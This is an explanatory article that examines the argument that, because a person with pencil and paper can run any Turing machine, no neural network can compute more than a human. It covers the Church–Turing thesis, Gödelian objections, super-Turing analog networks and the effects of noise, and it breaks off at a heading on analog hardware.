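# Turing completeness and the claim that no neural network can compute more than a human could

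## The claim and the terms it uses

A rule-based system, such as a programming language or a computer design, is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine when given unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine is an idealised calculating device that the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Nearly all programming languages in general use are Turing-complete, and so is the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A person with a pencil and enough paper and patience is too, because a Turing machine only follows a table of simple rules, which a person can also follow.

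Some people draw a conclusion about artificial intelligence from this. The neural networks behind current chatbots are programs that run on digital computers. If a person can work through any program by hand, a person can work through a neural network by hand, and then it seems that the network cannot do anything the person couldn't. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A person with pencil and paper can run any Turing machine.
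2. A neural network computes only what some Turing machine computes.
3. So a person could carry out any network's computation.
4. So no network can exceed human ability.

Some people use this reasoning to deny that superhuman minds are possible. In *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that brains are Turing-complete hardware limited only by speed and memory. He added a separate claim about software, that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. Others use the reasoning to deny that machines think or feel. Codedojo's *The pencil has no soul* argues from the Turing completeness of pencil and paper that chatbots are not sentient.

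### Turing machines

A computable function is a rule from inputs to outputs that some step-by-step procedure can work out in finitely many steps. Adding 1 to a number is a computable function. Finding the shortest route through a given list of cities is another, because a procedure can try every order and compare the lengths. The number of steps can be ten or ten to the hundredth power, as long as it is finite.

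In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) made the vague term "step-by-step procedure" exact by comparing a man computing a number to a machine with a finite number of "conditions", which later writers call states. He allowed only finitely many because human memory is limited. In place of paper, the machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or nothing, and it scans one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. Some of what it writes is the answer, and the rest is rough notes to "assist the memory".

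Turing argued that these operations include all those that people use when they compute a number. The general form of this claim is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can calculate by following a fixed method. It is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church.

For example, one Turing machine adds 1 to a number written in binary, which uses only the digits 0 and 1 (1011 is eight plus two plus one, or eleven). It has two working states, "seek" and "carry", and starts in "seek" on the leftmost digit.

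| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stay | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | stay | halt |

The "seek" rules take the machine to the right-hand end of the number. The "carry" rules then do what schoolchildren do in column addition: one plus one makes 0 with 1 to carry, and zero plus one makes 1 with nothing to carry, so the work is over. The last rule is for numbers such as 111, where the carry runs past the leftmost digit and needs a fresh square. Starting from 1011, the machine goes through eight steps:

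| After step | Tape | Square scanned | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1011 | first digit, 1 | seek |
| 1 | 1011 | second digit, 0 | seek |
| 2 | 1011 | third digit, 1 | seek |
| 3 | 1011 | fourth digit, 1 | seek |
| 4 | 1011 | blank after the number | seek |
| 5 | 1011 | fourth digit, 1 | carry |
| 6 | 1010 | third digit, 1 | carry |
| 7 | 1000 | second digit, 0 | carry |
| 8 | 1100 | second digit, 1 | halt |

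The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

This machine can only add 1, and a different task needs a different table. But Turing noticed that a table is itself text, so a machine can have one on its tape. He numbered the states and symbols and wrote each rule as a string of letters. State 2 becomes DAA, with one A for each unit; the blank, 0 and 1 become D, DC and DCC; and L means "move left". If "carry" is state 2, the rule "in carry, on a 1, write 0, move left, stay in carry" becomes DAADCCDCLDAA. Turing then replaced the letters with digits, so this rule becomes 311322324311 and a whole machine becomes one long whole number.

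A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape. It keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state, looks up the rule that applies, updates the record accordingly, and repeats. Such a machine can be small. The mathematician Yurii Rogozhin found one with four states, six symbols and 22 rules. Anyone who can follow those 22 rules without mistakes can, in principle, run any program, and the first step of the argument requires no more mathematical talent than that.

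A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate one universal machine. The definition assumes unlimited time and memory. No physical object has unlimited memory, so strictly speaking no laptop or brain is Turing-complete. In ordinary talk people waive this requirement or hedge, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did when he called brains and AI models "approximate" Turing machines in the exchange covered by The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) applies the relaxed standard and describes people as Turing-complete "in practical terms", at least when they have external supports such as pencil and paper. Whether unaided thinking would pass the strict test doesn't matter for the paper's purposes.

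### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many small units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with 0. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit passes 0 to the units after it.

The weights determine what the network computes, and training sets them. During training, a second program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the network.

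A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and each forward pass yields one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again to get the next. Current language models are transformers, a type of network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, so the numbers that represent "bank" are different near "river" than near "loan". Every operation involved is arithmetic on numbers with a limited number of digits, which a person can do.

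The second step of the argument sets an upper limit on what neural networks can compute. *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* derives this limit from the fact that a network on a digital computer works only with numbers that a Turing machine can compute. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves a different result, a lower bound, by showing that an idealised transformer can simulate any Turing machine. The argument does not depend on that proof, and the second step would still hold if transformers turned out to be much weaker than Turing machines.

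Let *N* be the set of functions that neural networks on digital computers compute, *T* the set that Turing machines compute, and *P* the set that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute from written rules. The first step is *T* ⊆ *P* (everything in *T* is also in *P*), the second is *N* ⊆ *T*, and together they imply the third, *N* ⊆ *P*. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so whether it belongs to *P* doesn't depend on how long the calculation takes or who thought of the method.

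### Four meanings of "could carry out"

The trouble comes from the words "could carry out", which have at least four meanings.

What a human "could" compute has four possible meanings. The first is *in principle*, where the person has unlimited time and paper, never tires and never makes a mistake. The second is *with the program supplied*, where someone provides the complete rules and the person only has to follow them. The third is *within a lifetime*, at the speed people actually read and write. The fourth is *by devising or understanding the method oneself*, where the person could have come up with the rules, or could at least explain why they give the right answer.

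The add-1 machine shows how running a program differs from understanding or writing it. If we replace the machine's two digits with a circle and a cross and give the table to a child who has never heard of binary, the child can run it perfectly on a row of forty marks, and so can add 1 to numbers in the hundreds of billions. Yet the child does not know that the marks are numbers, and could not have written the table. A comment under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that Turing completeness leaves out important features of human understanding.

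Time separates the meanings just as sharply. Suppose an adult who understands the table completely starts from 0 and runs the machine repeatedly until the tape shows a 1 followed by sixty 0s. That takes 2⁶⁰ runs, a little over a billion billion. At one run per second, without sleep, this would take about 37 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe. The adult could do it in principle, but nobody could finish within a lifetime. Deutsch likewise makes an exception for speed and memory when he says that people can run any program. His example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Many cases of it would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve.

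The argument's first step holds for a person who has unlimited time and a table of rules to follow, so the third step depends on both conditions too. With these included, the third step is that a person with unlimited time and paper, who has a network's weights and the rules for using them, could work out every output the network produces. This is true, but only of what the person could do in principle when given the program.

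The second condition still applies if the person does the training as well. A pseudonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, encyclopedism, imagines that with enough paper, ink and patience, a person could step through all the training data by hand and produce the same model. That person would not need to be given the weights, but would still need to be given the training procedure and the data. At the end, they would have a very long list of numbers without any idea what most of them were for.

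The fourth step is about ability, which people do not normally measure in that way. One chess player is stronger than another if she finds better moves in her head while the clock is running. A doctor is good at diagnosis if she can reach the right answer in time to help the patient. Ability in this ordinary sense means doing the thing within the time available, by a method one has worked out or at least understood. If a person would need a million years to reproduce a network's output, or could reproduce it only by following rules that meant nothing to her, then the network does something that she cannot do in the ordinary sense.

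A defender could reply that the fourth step means ability in principle, with the program supplied. On that reading the step does follow, but so does the conclusion that no grandmaster is better at chess than a beginner, because a beginner with the full listing of a champion-level chess program and centuries for each move would play at champion level. Likewise, nobody who can follow written rules would be worse than anyone else at any task that a program can do. This standard therefore can't be used to judge whether a machine might be better than all of us at chess or anything else.

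On their own, the four steps either change the meaning of "could" partway through or reach a conclusion that people who expect superhuman machines can accept. A stronger conclusion needs another premise, such as that people can always close the gap in speed and memory, or that anyone who can run a method can also, with effort, come to understand it or find it. Deutsch argues for both. He tells Patel that people could speed up their own thinking with whatever technology makes a machine think faster, and he supports the second premise with his universal-explainer claim. Neither premise is a theorem about Turing machines, and each needs its own evidence.

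## Why a person with pencil and paper can run any program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) points out that a person can work through a Turing machine's table without insight or ingenuity, which makes the first step of the argument easy to defend. The Church–Turing thesis is the much harder converse claim that a Turing machine can do everything a person can do by rule. Turing defended it by starting with a person at a desk and breaking the work into steps so small that a machine could do them.

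### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. In section 9 of "On Computable Numbers", Turing asks which processes such a person can carry out, and warns that any answer must ultimately appeal to intuition. He starts with paper divided into squares "like a child's arithmetic book", then sets limits on the person, each of which becomes a feature of his machine.

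| The person | Turing's reason | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| can work on a single row of squares | two-dimensional layouts are convenient but avoidable | has a tape |
| uses a finite number of different symbols | with infinitely many, some would look almost identical | has a finite set of symbols |
| sees a limited number of squares at once | long strings need more than one look | scans a fixed number of squares |
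| shifts attention a limited distance at a time | a person must recognise the new squares immediately | moves a limited distance |
| changes one symbol at a time | larger changes split into single ones | writes one symbol per step |
| has a finite number of states of mind | with infinitely many, some would be so close that the person would confuse them | has a finite number of states |

Turing illustrates the limit on what a person can see at once by noting that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Similarly, a mathematician who meets a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper has to compare numbers figure by figure to find the theorem, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Recognising a long string therefore takes many small steps, which a machine can carry out.

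The machine in the table scans several squares at once, while an ordinary Turing machine scans only one. Both can compute the same things, because a machine can keep track of what it has scanned by changing its state. If a person sees five squares at a glance, and each is blank or holds a 0 or a 1, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible views. An ordinary machine can scan the five squares in turn and finish in a different state for each view. It needs more steps and more states than the person, but still only finitely many states.

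Turing shows that his analysis can do without the vague term "state of mind." He imagines a person who does one step of a calculation at a sitting, then leaves and forgets the work. Before leaving, the person writes a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape determine the rest of the calculation, so the person doesn't have to remember anything between sittings. Different people who never meet could therefore each do a step, as long as they can read the notes.

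### The paper machine

In 1936 Turing designed a machine to do a person's work. "Intelligent Machinery", his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes how a man can act as a machine by carrying out a written set of rules. Turing calls the man and the rules together a "paper machine". He says that a man with paper, pencil and an eraser who keeps strictly to the rules is in effect a universal machine.

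Turing's example is chess. Two poor players, A and C, sit in separate rooms, and a third person, B, operates a paper machine that plays chess. C plays either A or the paper machine and tries to tell which it is. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and wrote that he had tried a version of the experiment himself. He advised choosing someone who knew both mathematics and chess as B, but only so that the work would go reasonably fast. B's own opinion of the position did not affect the moves.

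### Paper, time, errors and boredom

The first step assumes unlimited paper and time, and a person who never makes a mistake or gets bored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the importance of these assumptions with the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula is true for every combination of "true" and "false" among its basic parts. Three parts have eight combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A clerk could test any formula this way in principle, but in practice the method becomes unworkable after a few parts.

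Before electronic machines, many thousands of people did this kind of work in business, government and research. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a huge set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a much larger group only added and subtracted. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English inventor Charles Babbage wrote that nine-tenths of this group knew no arithmetic beyond those two operations, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. The job clearly didn't require understanding, which may even have got in the way.

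The work was slow and error-prone. Martin Weik's army history *The ENIAC Story* (1961) says that a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate a shell's 60-second flight path. The science writer Dionysius Lardner reported in 1834 that forty volumes of mathematical tables, picked at random, had 3,700 acknowledged errors, although printers were responsible for some of them. The best-known case is William Shanks, an English schoolmaster who spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi and found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th decimal place, which made the remaining digits worthless because every later step built on the mistake.

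Even a low error rate ruins a long calculation. If a clerk makes one mistake in every 10,000 steps on average, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is about 37 percent, and the chance of completing 100,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that two clerks do each step separately, compare results, and repeat the step whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, both will go wrong on the same step only about once in 100 million steps, and they will miss the error only if they both make the same one. This raises the chance of completing 100,000 steps correctly to about 99.9 percent or better. More checking can raise it further, so the assumption of perfect accuracy mostly reduces to the assumption of unlimited time. The assumption about boredom does too, since a tired clerk can use Turing's notes to hand over to a fresh one.

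### Why an unaided brain is not Turing-complete

Without paper, a person could not run every program, because a brain has a limited number of distinguishable states. Suppose someone watches a row of circles go by, one at a time, followed by a row of crosses, and has to say whether there were as many crosses as circles without writing anything down. To keep the numbers small, suppose this person's brain has only 1,000 distinguishable states. There are 1,001 possible rows with between 1 and 1,001 circles, so at least two of them must leave the brain in the same state. If those are the rows of 412 and 806 circles, and 412 crosses follow, the person will give the same answer in both cases, and one of the answers will be wrong.

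A real brain has vastly more than 1,000 states, but it would still fail on a long enough row. A Turing machine with a short table never fails at this task, because it can go back and forth along its tape and mark off one circle and one cross at a time. A person with enough paper can do the same.

Any real computer, like the unaided brain, has finite memory. A laptop with 16 billion bytes of memory has 128 billion bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so its memory can be in 2 to the power of 128 billion states. That number is finite, though it has more than 38 billion digits. When the memory is full we can buy another disk, just as a person can fetch more paper, until the supply of matter runs out. To simulate a computer with a fixed amount of memory, a person needs only a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of paper.

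### What the thesis covers

The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules. The lecture slides *The Church-Turing-Kleene Thesis* quote a wording by Jack Copeland and Richard Sylvan that refers to "an idealised human clerk working mechanically with paper and pencil". The thesis is not a claim that a Turing machine can do whatever any physical machine can do.

Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can compute. People often confuse this with a broader claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, wrote that Turing had proved that the machine can compute any function that any computer of any design can compute. Copeland objects to this in an earlier edition of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. To extend Turing's result to every possible computer, we need to know what kinds of computer physics allows.

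Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, noticed that Turing's proof assumes a human clerk who writes one symbol at a time, which needn't be true of a machine. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, every cell updates at once, however large the grid is. Gandy therefore made a separate argument for machines. Copeland and Shagrir explain in *Physical Computation* that he proved that any machine that obeys four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine. His result covers many parallel machines, so working in parallel doesn't by itself let a machine compute anything new. But his principles don't cover every machine we can describe.

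One exception is the accelerating Turing machine, which takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never exceeds 2, it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. It could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for all cases. It would write 0 for "never stops", simulate the other machine, and change the 0 to 1 if the simulation stopped. The answer could be read after two moments.

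Nobody knows how to build such a machine. In *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (2019), Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir also discuss a proposal in which a computer stays on Earth and runs forever while an observer travels into a rotating black hole. On the observer's clock, the computer's endless run takes a finite time. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" that the actual universe goes beyond what a Turing machine can calculate, but they think it would be premature to rule this out. So the Church–Turing thesis alone can't support the second step of the argument, which is about machines and has to rest on facts about digital computers.

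The thesis doesn't show that the mind is a computer either. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* recounts the writer's astonishment at finding an encyclopedia entry under his own name which said that, if the thesis is correct, computers can "reproduce mental processes". This doesn't follow, because the thesis covers what people do when they follow rules, and some people believe that we can also do things that no set of rules could capture.

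### Could human thought exceed any Turing machine?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument for this belief in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. Because the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

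Lucas applies this to a machine that is supposed to match his mathematical ability. The statements the machine can prove form a system of the kind Gödel described, so there is a sentence the machine can't prove. But Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. He can therefore do something the machine can't, and since the same argument works for any machine, he concludes that he is not a machine.

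The weak point in Lucas's argument is that he has to know the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared. It is hard to see how anyone could know that a machine complicated enough to match a mathematician is consistent, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one, and so could not write down its Gödel sentence.

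The mathematician Max Newman had given another reply in 1949, according to philosophy seminar notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He said that Gödel's unprovable sentences come from a definite rule, so a machine could also produce them, add each one to its axioms and continue. Lucas answers that the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and that a person can always go beyond the system. But if the person does so by following a rule, a machine can follow the same rule.

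For people to compute more than any program can, they would therefore have to keep finding methods that no single rule covers. In 1936 Turing described a sequence of digits that would require this. People might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but after enough of them they would need "an essentially new method" to go on. Gödel thought the mind might be able to do this. He objected that Turing had overlooked that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This is possible, but nobody has shown that people can keep inventing new methods forever. Penrose suggested that undiscovered physics in the brain makes mathematical insight possible, but no experiment has confirmed this.

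Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence depends on the brain and body, which form a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce its behaviour. Because computers can only run mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will have general intelligence like ours. But a machine doesn't have to reproduce a brain to do what the brain does. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's nervous system. And even if we can't predict exactly what a particular brain will do, a machine might still behave like *some* intelligent person. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. Chatbots have since held long conversations on almost any subject, although a defender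 of the book could deny that this is mastery.

Suppose Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith are right that human thought exceeds every Turing machine. Let *H* be the set of functions that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute by any means, including insight that no rules capture. Following written rules is one of those means, so *P* ⊆ *H*. Together with the first two steps of the argument, this gives *N* ⊆ *T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *H*. On this supposition, *H* has members that *T* lacks, but everything in *N* is still in *P*. The third step still holds because a person with such insight can also follow a table of rules.

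This does not support the fourth step either. If people can see the truth of some sentences that no machine can prove, then no machine will match them at that one task, but a machine could still play better chess or make better diagnoses.

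## Why a neural network computes nothing beyond a Turing machine

The second step of the argument is that a neural network computes only what some Turing machine computes. It relies on the fact that we can translate any algorithm for a digital computer into a program for a Turing machine, as *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) points out. This works because a computer chip, like a Turing machine, changes a finite pattern of symbols by fixed rules. We still need to check that a neural network is an algorithm that a digital computer can run, even when it picks words at random or takes in pictures from a camera.

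### A forward pass by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output *y* should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, stand between the inputs and the output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Here max(0, ...) means that a negative total becomes 0. The −1 is a constant that training sets along with the weights. There are only four possible inputs:

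| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Each row takes six operations: add the inputs, compare the total with 0, subtract 1, compare again, double *h*₂, and subtract. Without the comparisons, the output would be a weighted sum, *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *c*, which cannot match every row. The top row would require *c* = 0 and the middle rows would require *a* = *b* = 1, but then two 1s would give 2 instead of 0.

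A language model's forward pass is a much longer list of the same kind. It also includes divisions, square roots and exponentials, which computers work out by short procedures. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 is close to the exponential of *x* when *x* is small. For *x* = 0.5 it gives 1.646, and the true value is 1.649. Adding more terms gives more correct digits, and the program stops after a fixed number of terms.

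The computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns, so a table of about 4.3 billion entries would cover every possible multiplication of two 16-bit numbers, and a person could look up each product.

To get exactly the same output, the person also has to round as the computer does and add the numbers in the same order. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Chips that do many additions at once don't always do them in the same order, which is one reason a language model can give different answers to the same question. A person can follow whatever order the chip used on a particular run.

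A simpler argument doesn't depend on the network's arithmetic. A language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. If the model has 50,000 different tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of ways to fill the window has 4,699 digits. Because that number is finite, a finite table can pair every possible input with the network's output, and a Turing machine could have that table built into its rules. The same is true of any device with finitely many possible inputs and a fixed output for each, whatever happens inside it. A network would therefore have to accept inputs of unlimited length to compute something no Turing machine can.

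### Random choices and outside inputs

The forward pass gives every token a probability, and chatbots often use these probabilities to draw the next token at random instead of choosing the most likely one. The "random" numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If "tea" and "coffee" are equally likely, and the program picks "tea" for numbers below 8, it will pick tea, tea, coffee, coffee. Anyone with the seed and the formula will get the same four words.

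Some computers get their random numbers from physical noise instead, and a person can get them from a coin or dice. To choose a token with probability 5/8, the person assigns it five of the eight equally likely results of three coin tosses, then tosses the coin three times. The person's text will probably differ from the machine's, just as two runs of the machine would probably differ from each other, but each possible text is equally likely to come from the person as from the machine.

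Fair coins don't let a machine compute new functions. Suppose a program tosses a coin ten times and then answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 3/4. A person without a coin can run the program on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and take the more common answer, which 768 of the runs will give.

A network's output may also depend on things the network doesn't compute, such as a user's question, a camera image or a search result. If a chatbot looks up the temperature in Oslo and reports that it is 4 degrees, neither the network nor a person with its weights could work out that reply without the reading. A fair comparison therefore gives the person the same inputs. At any point in a conversation, the inputs so far are a finite string of symbols, and a person who has that string and any random draws can work out the next output as before. Nobody could do this fast enough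 to steer a car from its camera images, but a person with enough time could still work out the same outputs.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks without fixed precision. In a recurrent network, the units' outputs become inputs at the next step, and the network can run for any number of steps on an input of any length. Each unit in their networks computes a weighted sum and clips it, so values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

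Siegelmann and Sontag's early results are about networks with rational weights, which are ratios of whole numbers. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) builds a universal Turing machine from fewer than 100,000 units, and *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992) reduces that number to about 1,000.

A finite network can hold an unlimited tape because a unit's output can have any number of digits. In a decimal version of this encoding, we write each 0 on the tape as a 1 and each 1 as a 3, so 011 becomes 0.133. To add a symbol at the front, the network divides by 10 and adds 0.1 or 0.3. To read the front symbol, it multiplies by 10, subtracts 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For 0.133 this gives 1.33 − 2 = −0.67, which becomes 0. For 0.331 it gives 3.31 − 2 = 1.31, which becomes 1. Two such numbers can hold the parts of the tape on either side of the scanned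 square.

Networks with rational weights still can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. A person can do exact arithmetic with fractions of any length, so every step of the network is a calculation they could do by rule. These networks and Turing machines compute exactly the same functions.

*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) goes further and allows any real number as a weight. Some real numbers, such as pi, add no computing power, because a program can produce as many of their digits as anyone wants. But no program can do this for most real numbers, because we can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, while no such list can include all the real numbers.

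An uncomputable number can encode the answers to a question that no program can settle, such as which Turing machines eventually stop. Turing numbered his machines, so we can list them all. Let the *n*th decimal digit of a weight *w* be 3 if the *n*th machine stops when started on an empty tape, and 1 if it runs forever. Suppose *w* begins 0.31331. To find out whether the fourth machine stops, the network multiplies, subtracts and clips to remove the first three digits one at a time and read the fourth. That digit is 3, so the machine stops. With this one weight, the network gives the right answer for every machine on the list.

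Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction is more general. For each input length, there is a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that gives the right answer for every input of that length. They encode all these circuits, one after another, in the base-9 digits of a single weight, using only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. This leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish two almost equal numbers to read a digit. An 8 marks the start of each circuit. For an input of seven symbols, the network counts 8s until it reaches the seventh, then copies the circuit that follows and runs it. All the other weights can be rational.

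With the right weight, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of 0s and 1s. The time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the string, because a circuit may amount to a list of answers for all 2ⁿ strings of length *n*. If the time may grow at most in proportion to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, the network can answer only questions that have reasonably small circuits, a class known as P/poly. This class still includes some questions that no Turing machine can answer.

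The loops matter here because rational weights of moderate length can replace any real weights in a network without loops that is made of simple units like those in the worked example, as Maass (1997) showed in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*.

### The answers were already in the weight

Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. The logician Martin Davis thought that Siegelmann had achieved it only by assuming it. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he argued that the weights are in effect inputs, so "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". The network with the weight *w* only looks up whether a machine stops, since the answer was in the weight from the start.

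Davis was replying to José Félix Costa, who had defended Siegelmann's work. Costa said that the inputs are finite and ordinary, that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly, and that he was not claiming anyone could build such a computer. The match is a theorem, but it doesn't explain where the uncomputable part comes from, which was Davis's question.

His objection also applies when we compare networks with people. A person given the digits of *w* can look up the fourth one as well as the network can. No sheet of paper can hold all of the infinitely many digits, but a person needs only finitely many of them for any single answer. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that, for a given network, the number of binary digits that matter grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

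Training on a digital computer can't produce an uncomputable weight, because the computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits, and any number with finitely many digits is computable.

Later proposals rely on a different uncomputable ingredient. *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2014) claims that networks can compute more than a Turing machine if their weights can change in any way as they run. But if a program makes the changes, as in ordinary training, a Turing machine can make them too.

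On her laboratory's page *Super-Turing Computation*, Siegelmann describes a network with rational weights and a biased coin. The coin gives a 1 with probability *p*, which may be an uncomputable number. The other units receive only 0s and 1s, but the proportion of 1s over many tosses reveals the digits of *p*. Finding ten binary digits takes roughly a million tosses, and each further digit multiplies that number by about four. A person with the same coin could find the digits in the same way.

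Whether nature contains such coins is a question for physics. A commenter on the philosophy post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) warns against settling it by definition. If we define "observable" quantities so that no uncomputable one can ever be an input, hypercomputation becomes impossible only because of how we defined the word.

### What noise does to the extra power

Even if nature did supply the weight *w*, a physical network would have to read its digits. The network multiplies by 10 each time it removes a digit, which also multiplies any error by 10. An error of one part in a billion grows to a whole unit after nine digits. The best atomic clocks are accurate to roughly one part in 10¹⁸. A weight with that accuracy would hold only about 18 of the answers, which could also be stored in a short list.

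Siegelmann and Sontag point out that their networks tolerate small errors. This is true for any given number of steps, but longer calculations require smaller errors. They also concede that their work may not be relevant to brains, because it relies on infinite precision and researchers often treat neurons as low-precision devices.

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that, under mild mathematical conditions, even the slightest noise reduces a neural network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. In their model, random noise disturbs the network's values at every step, and the network only has to be correct with a probability some fixed amount above one half. The noise blurs nearby states together, so only finitely many remain distinguishable, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited time.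 Like the unaided brain, the network will therefore fail to compare the numbers of circles and crosses once the rows are long enough.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, does even more damage because it occasionally causes large disturbances. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that no recurrent network with this noise can reliably tell whether a string of any length begins with 0. At every step, the noise erases part of the effect of earlier symbols. If it erases 1 percent of the remaining effect per step, less than one part in 20,000 is left after 1,000 steps. For long strings, a reliable answer can depend only on a fixed number of symbols at the end. Sontag also helped to prove that recurrent networks without noise can exceed Turing machines, but ordinary noise leaves them far weaker than Turing machines.

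Digital chips are noisy too, but they keep pulling each voltage back to one of two levels before the errors add up. Maass and Orponen show that recurrent networks can also keep errors from adding up, so that for any task a finite automaton can do, some network does it perfectly if the noise stays below a certain limit. A laptop with fixed memory is a finite automaton, so a noisy analog network of fixed size can't compute anything that a large enough laptop couldn't.

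### Analog and neuromorphic hardware

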